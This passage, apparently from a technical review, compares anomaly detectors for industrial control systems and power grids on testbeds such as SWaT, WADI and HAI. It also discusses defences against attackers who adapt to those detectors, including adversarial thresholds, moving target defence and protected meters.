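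A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a plant and keeps correcting itself with the plant's readings. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, built one from a linear model that they fitted to normal data. Their detector compares the latest 60 residuals as a group with the residuals of normal operation. If normal residuals have a mean of zero and covariance Σ, and the latest ones from *p* sensors have mean *m* and covariance *V*, the anomaly score is

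*D* = ½ [tr(Σ⁻¹*V*) − *p* + *m*ᵀΣ⁻¹*m* + ln(|Σ| / |*V*|)].

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, for Gaussian data. It is zero when the mean and covariance both have their normal values. Suppose two sensors normally have independent residuals with a variance of one. An attack gives the residuals a correlation of 0.9 but leaves each sensor's mean and variance unchanged, so a detector that checked each sensor separately would find nothing unusual. The first three terms then cancel, and the last gives *D* = ½ ln(1/0.19) = 0.83.

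Kreso and colleagues set the twin's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on attack-free data. They state this rule only for the twin, so differences in thresholds may explain part of the gaps below. USAD is a pair of autoencoders trained against each other.

| Detector | F1, SWaT | F1, WADI | Precision, SWaT | Precision, WADI | Recall, SWaT | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 0.832 | 0.615 | 0.910 | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.505 |
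| TranAD | 0.825 | 0.602 | 0.885 | 0.751 | 0.772 | 0.501 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.570 | 0.892 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.475 |
| USAD | 0.795 | 0.542 | 0.871 | 0.682 | 0.731 | 0.450 |
| Principal components | 0.651 | 0.395 | 0.852 | 0.551 | 0.528 | 0.306 |

The twin beat TranAD by only 0.007 in F1 on SWaT and 0.013 on WADI. On SWaT, it led because it raised fewer false alarms, although TranAD detected slightly more of the attacked readings. Principal component analysis had respectable precision on SWaT but missed nearly half of the attacked readings. Kreso and colleagues attribute this to the method's lack of memory, which makes gradual attacks hard to detect.

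The twin's covariance estimate is also weak on WADI. Sixty residuals from 127 channels can't determine a full covariance matrix, so the score depends partly on a small constant the researchers add to make the calculation possible.

The difference in detection speed was larger, though it comes from a single SWaT attack that lasted more than eight minutes. The twin raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, TranAD after 88.0 and USAD after 112.5. The level in the water tank rises six centimetres a minute, so it would rise about another 4.5 centimetres in the 44.5 seconds between the twin's alarm and TranAD's.

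The twin also took 0.12 milliseconds per reading on a desktop processor, compared with 75 milliseconds for TranAD. SWaT produces one reading a second, so both are fast enough on that machine, but the difference could matter on a small industrial controller.

### Where simple methods hold up

SWaT is a poor test of whether complicated detectors are better than simple ones. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) reran a set of detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI without point adjustment. The simplest one scores each window of readings by how far the most unusual sensor's average is from normal. On SWaT, it had a ROC area of 0.988, above TranAD and USAD, both at 0.972. Its ROC area fell to 0.81 on HAI and 0.56 on WADI, which means many attacks in those datasets don't push any one sensor's average far from normal.

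Simple methods that use several sensors did better on WADI. The isolation forest had a ROC area of 0.73, close to TranAD's 0.72. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), principal component analysis scored 0.92 on SWaT and 0.85 on WADI, and a convolutional neural network scored 0.92 on SWaT and 0.87 on WADI.

Apartsin and Aperstein's own detector, LatAD, had the largest ROC area on all three testbeds, at 0.993 on SWaT, 0.949 on HAI and 0.862 on WADI. It groups sensors that normally vary together, compresses each group's readings with a neural network and fits a Gaussian mixture to the result. Its lead was widest on "difficult" attacks, those that the simple rule missed at a strict threshold. On HAI, its ROC area on these attacks was 0.85, against 0.76 for an autoencoder and 0.44 for TranAD.

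Leaving out every attack with one very unusual sensor lowers the scores of detectors that react mainly to such sensors, which helps explain why several fell below 0.5. When the researchers excluded attacks that any of six simple statistics could reveal, LatAD's lead on HAI shrank, with a score of 0.675 against 0.622 for a linear regression. On WADI, the isolation forest and LatAD were about level, at 0.71 and 0.70. LatAD is still a promising design, but its developers chose some of its parts using these same three testbeds.

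A simple method can also have a good ROC area without producing useful alarms. In *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), an isolation forest on HAI had a recall of 0.92 but a precision of 0.04, with 328 separate false alarms. A detector based on a digital twin missed more attacks but raised fewer false alarms.

### Why rankings change

The clearest pattern across these studies is that detectors do better when they compare related measurements. GeCo on the laboratory grid, the multi-channel detectors in the simulated car and the physics-informed networks on the 300-point grid all outperformed alternatives that lacked such comparisons. The physics-informed networks provide the strongest evidence because the researchers tested the same kinds of network with and without the physical checks. The advantage is smaller or absent when an attack pushes one sensor far out of range, as many attacks in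 SWaT do.

A ranking of named detectors is much less stable. The table compares ROC areas from three studies:

| Detector | Study | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranAD | Shi and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| TranAD | Apartsin and Aperstein | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| GDN | Shi and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| GDN | Apartsin and Aperstein | 0.97 | not tested | not tested |
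| Isolation forest | *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* | 0.32 | 0.85 | not tested |
| Isolation forest | Apartsin and Aperstein | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

In Shi and colleagues' comparison, a different detector did best on each testbed. GeCo came first on SWaT, NSIBF on WADI, and TranAD on HAI, although TranAD was the worst of five detectors on SWaT.

The choice of normal test data probably explains much of the disagreement over SWaT. Shi and colleagues took both normal and attacked readings from the later recording, after the drift that made many normal readings look unusual. Apartsin and Aperstein took attacked readings from the later recording but normal readings from the end of the earlier one. Any change in the plant between the two recordings would then help a detector separate normal from attacked readings, even if the change had nothing to do with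 the attacks.

The best method also depends on the plant and the attack. A range check works where attacks are crude, and a low-rank method works where a few causes drive the readings of many sensors. PASAD needs patterns that repeat, and EPASAD's gains over it were measured in two simulations. Rankings can reverse with the type of attack even within one system, as in the building-automation test, where the isolation forest detected tampering well but missed floods of messages.

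## What makes a detector harder to evade?

Most of these comparisons used a fixed set of attacks. An intruder who finds out which detector a plant uses can adapt the manipulation to evade it, so a good defence has to limit what even a well-informed attacker can do. Some defences change only the detector's thresholds or training, while others require new equipment or changes to the plant.

### Thresholds chosen with the attacker in mind

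A plant with a separate detector for each important sensor can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms in total, but it doesn't have to divide them evenly among the detectors. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) looked for a better division on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. They monitored five sensors that are subject to safety limits, such as reactor pressure. A linear regression predicted each sensor's reading from 36 other sensors and nine control signals, and a residual above the threshold raised an alarm.

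They treated the choice of thresholds as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. The defender sets the thresholds τ. An attacker who knows the thresholds and the model then falsifies a limited number of sensors as much as possible without raising an alarm. The defender therefore looks for the thresholds that

minimise maxₛ *D*ₛ(τ), subject to *FA*(τ) ≤ *FA*(τ₀) + γ.

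Here *D*ₛ is the total error an undetected attacker can introduce into sensor *s* over a set period, *FA* is the number of false alarms, τ₀ is the original thresholds and γ is the number of extra false alarms the operator will accept.

The search starts from the original thresholds. In each round, the program lowers the threshold on the sensor where an undetected attack could have the most effect, which adds false alarms. It then raises the threshold on the sensor where an attack could have the least effect, by enough to remove about as many false alarms as were added. In the chemical plant, it first lowered the threshold for the level in the product stripper and raised the one for reactor temperature.

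Ghafouri and colleagues report that this "significantly" reduced the impact of an undetected attack without increasing the total number of false alarms. They show the size of the reduction only in a chart, without a percentage.

A rough calculation suggests that allowing more false alarms on one sensor and fewer on another may bring only a modest gain. Suppose two sensors have bell-shaped residuals with a standard deviation of one, and both thresholds are 3. If an undetected attack can do damage equal to twice the threshold on the first sensor and half the threshold on the second, the worst-case damage is 6. Changing the thresholds to 2.8 and 3.6 lowers it to 5.6 with about the same total number of false alarms. With five such sensors, allowing nearly all the false alarms on the one where an attack can do the most damage would reduce the worst case by about 18%. The gain in a real plant could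 be larger, because a tighter threshold on one sensor can also limit what an attacker does to related ones.

The method needs no new equipment, but someone must decide which sensors are critical and how to compare an error in pressure with one in temperature. The search may also stop at thresholds that are good but not the best, and Ghafouri and colleagues tested the method only with linear regression. Neural networks predicted sensor readings more accurately but often let an attacker do more without being detected. Accurate predictions of normal readings are therefore poor evidence that a detector will resist manipulation.

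### Training on manipulated examples

Developers can also generate manipulated data and train a detector to recognise it. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried this on SWaT and WADI in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They first tested a detector that uses a neural network to predict the next readings and CUSUM to add up the prediction errors. Their attacker had full knowledge of the network and added 1% or 10% noise to the data. On SWaT, 1% noise on the sensors alone cut recall from 0.86 to 0.53.

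They then trained two classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest, to distinguish manipulated data from the original. The table gives the neural network's accuracy on SWaT. Half of the data was manipulated, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Noise in the training data | Tested on sensors, 1% | Tested on sensors, 10% | Tested on sensors and actuators, 1% | Tested on sensors and actuators, 10% |
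|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Sensors and actuators, 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sensors and actuators, 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classifier detected the kind of noise it had trained on almost perfectly, but it often did no better than guessing on other kinds. Training on the weakest noise gave the broadest protection. When the training data included altered actuator values, the classifier missed manipulations of the sensors alone, probably because it had learned to rely on odd actuator values.

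Jia and colleagues conclude that such a defence is hard to design without information about the attack, but their random forest gives some reason for optimism. When trained on the weakest noise, it was 99% accurate in all four SWaT tests, and on WADI it was at least 99% accurate whatever it was trained on. However, the attacker designed the noise to mislead the original detector and did not adapt it to either classifier.

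Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained three classifiers on normal SWaT data and 112,480 manipulated samples. They report 95% accuracy, but this figure is misleading because a random forest that caught none of the attacked readings still had an accuracy of 88%. Their best classifier caught 34,060 of 53,900 attacked readings without a false alarm, for a recall of 63% and an F1 of 0.77. The paper lists a recall of 1.0 for both classifiers because it counts normal readings, not attacks, as the positive class.

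Mustafa and colleagues also made the manipulated samples by altering readings from the attack recording they used for the test. The training data included altered copies of those readings but not the originals, so the result is weak evidence about new attacks. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapted to the retrained classifiers.

A study of medical data suggests that the benefit of a detector's training method can depend on how much the attacker knows. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained anomaly detectors on data from selected patients, including manipulated samples. Compared with training on all patients' normal data, this raised recall by 16.2% when the attacker could not see inside the targeted model (black-box), but by only 3.9% when the attacker could (white-box). Precision stayed largely the same.

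### Tracking the state of the process

How much a reading normally varies often depends on what the plant is doing. A tank's level reading might vary by two centimetres while the pump runs, because of ripples, but by only half a centimetre when the pump is off. A single threshold has to allow for the ripples, whereas a detector that also receives the pump's state can use a tighter threshold when the pump is off.

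In *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019) built a detector that uses more of this context. They assumed an attacker who can alter network traffic and has a model of the plant. The attacker's false readings keep each residual too small for CUSUM to accumulate, so changing the threshold on the running total would not help.

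Their detector uses eight values. Four are current values: the actuator command, the level reading, the predicted level and the residual. The other four are sums over the past two minutes of the commands, the changes in the reading, the changes in the prediction and the residuals. A classifier learns from labelled recordings which combinations indicate an attack.

A random forest classifier achieved 99.35% precision and 99.56% recall, which Ghaeini and colleagues call sensitivity. These figures cover one type of attack on one tank-filling process in SWaT, and the classifier was trained on labelled examples of that attack. The choice of classifier also mattered, since a support vector machine with the same inputs caught only 15% of attacked readings.

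The test by Ghaeini and colleagues probably made detection look easier than it would be in practice. They split three days of data at random into training and test sets, so the overlapping two-minute sums probably leaked information between them. With simulated extra noise in the reported level, the random forest missed up to 4.5% of attacked readings instead of 0.4%. Its false-positive rate without the extra noise was 0.04%, or about 35 wrongly flagged readings a day at one reading a second.

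The results are good evidence that an attack can leave traces in the recent history of a process even when its residuals are tiny. They don't show whether the detector would catch a different attack, or one by an attacker who knew about the eight values.

### Changing the detector and the grid

Coordinated false readings can fool the residual test on an electricity grid only if they match the grid's current electrical properties. Operators can change some of those properties so that an attacker's information goes out of date, which is a form of moving target defence.

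Suppose two parallel power lines connect the same two points. In the simplified model of a grid, the power on each line equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by the line's reactance, which measures how much the line opposes alternating current. With an angle difference of 0.05 and a reactance of 0.10 on both lines, each carries 0.50 units. If an attacker adds 0.20 to both readings, they still agree.

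If the operator raises the second line's reactance to 0.125, that line carries only 0.40 units. The same false additions now give readings of 0.70 and 0.60, which imply angle differences of 0.070 and 0.075. Both lines connect the same points, so the two angle differences should be equal, and the mismatch increases the residual.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) combines changes to line reactances with a pool of neural networks that are trained on different datasets and repeatedly updated. False data that mislead one network often fail against another. In simulated grids, the pool alone was up to 94.2% accurate at detecting manipulations designed to pass both the residual test and a neural detector. Changing the reactances as well raised the accuracy above 99%.

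Operators have to train several networks and accept somewhat higher generation costs, because the altered lines are no longer at their cheapest settings. Changing the reactances without the pool of networks can also work, but the changes have to be large and therefore expensive. Both parts of the defence depend on the attacker having outdated information, so an intruder who quickly obtained the new settings and networks might regain the advantage. The accuracy figures don't show how many false alarms operators would receive.

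### Readings the attacker cannot change

An intruder who controls both the level sensor and the pressure gauge in the water tank can make their readings match a false level of 3.0 metres while the real level rises to 3.6. A float switch at 3.5 metres, with its own wire to the control room, would reveal the manipulation because the intruder can't alter its signal. The switch doesn't help if the real level stays below 3.5 metres, so an independent sensor has to measure something that the hidden change affects.

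For electricity grids, researchers have worked out exactly how many protected readings are enough. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, proved that detecting coordinated false data in the linear model requires a protected set of "basic measurements", and that such a set is sufficient. The protected meters must be able to determine the grid's whole state by themselves. If *H*_P contains the rows of the grid model for the protected meters and there are *n* unknown state variables, the condition is

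rank(*H*_P) = *n*.

At least *n* meters therefore need protection, which can mean several hundred in a large grid. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, asked which meters to secure first when an operator can't afford them all. Their simulated grid with 57 connection points has 56 unknown state variables and 80 meters. The table shows the smallest number of meters that would protect a random selection of state variables, averaged over 50 selections:

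| State variables protected | Secure meters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 |
| 9 | 25.4 |
| 19 | 34.6 |
| 29 | 40.7 |
| 39 | 46.2 |
| 49 | 51.8 |

Protecting the first variable takes many secure meters because a meter on a power line measures only the difference between the line's two ends. A distant point therefore needs an unbroken chain of secure measurements back to the grid's reference point. Later variables are often close to an existing chain, so going from 39 to 49 protected variables takes fewer than six extra meters.

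Finding the smallest sufficient set of meters is computationally hard. Bi and Zhang estimated that an exact search would take more than five days on a grid with 300 connection points, while their approximate method took less than two seconds. On the 57-point grid, the approximate method's sets had about one more meter than the minimum on average.

Operators can also install phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. *Smart Grid Integrity Attacks* shows that *p* + 1 secure units at carefully chosen points can neutralise any *p* attacks, although finding the minimum number is again a hard problem.

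These proofs are stronger evidence than a good score on a list of attacks, but they assume that the protected meters are secure. Guards, cameras and tamper-proof communications cost money, and an intruder might still get past them. The proofs also use simplified grid models. Bi and Zhang show that their selection remains valid in a fuller model if the attacker changes only the estimated voltage angles, but it may not be the cheapest if the attacker also changes the voltage magnitudes.

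Where full protection is too expensive, a blind-spot audit like the one described earlier can help identify which readings to check first. Software checks against physical laws cost less than new sensors and greatly reduced missed attacks on the simulated 300-point grid. However, false readings that obey those laws can still pass the checks.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

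A test with an uninformed attacker can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Engineers derived 23 rules from SWaT's design. One requires that if the level in the first tank is at or below 500 millimetres, the inlet valve is open 12 seconds later. Jia and colleagues designed manipulated data to mislead the neural detector alone, and these rules caught 88% of it. With the rules in place, the detector's accuracy was 86%.

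In the next test, the attacker could check whether data would pass the rules but could not see the rules. The new data passed, and the detector's accuracy fell to 40%. The 88% figure therefore applies only to an attacker who ignores the rules. The rules are still useful because evading them takes more work and more access.

The 40% figure can also make the attack look more successful than it was. Recall was still 0.76, but precision had fallen to 0.14, so most of the errors were false alarms. Staff would have received many alerts, though they might have stopped trusting them. Jia and colleagues did not investigate whether the manipulations could be turned into an attack that disrupts the plant.

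A fair test repeats the search for an attack after the defence is in place. Urbina and colleagues point out that an ordinary ROC curve uses the same attacks at every threshold, whereas an adaptive attacker would choose a new one for each threshold. Chen and colleagues similarly object to training on manipulated examples, which can work against a fixed attack but fail against an adaptive one.

The test setting affects what researchers can measure. Recordings from a working plant give the most realistic false-alarm rates, but researchers usually can't attack the plant to measure the damage. In a simulation they can try any attack safely, but the false-alarm rates are less realistic. A testbed allows some of both, within limits. For example, Urbina and colleagues couldn't test some attacks on real pumps because rapid switching would have damaged them.

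Researchers can avoid overstating either the attack or the defence by reporting results for both uninformed and informed attackers, with and without the defence, at the same false-alarm rate. They also need to state the threat model and how thoroughly they searched for an attack, since a failed search doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. Contaminated training data needs a separate test. Ozbek and colleagues found no earlier study comparing many kinds of detector under the same contamination.

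The test should also include what the plant does after an alarm. If every alarm shuts the plant down automatically, an attacker who can cause false alarms can stop production without evading the detector. For automatic responses, Urbina and colleagues suggest measuring the harm from a false response instead of the false alarms. In earlier work, some of them studied a controller that ignores its sensors after an alarm and relies on a model of the plant. They checked that a false alarm would never make this controller drive the plant into an unsafe state.
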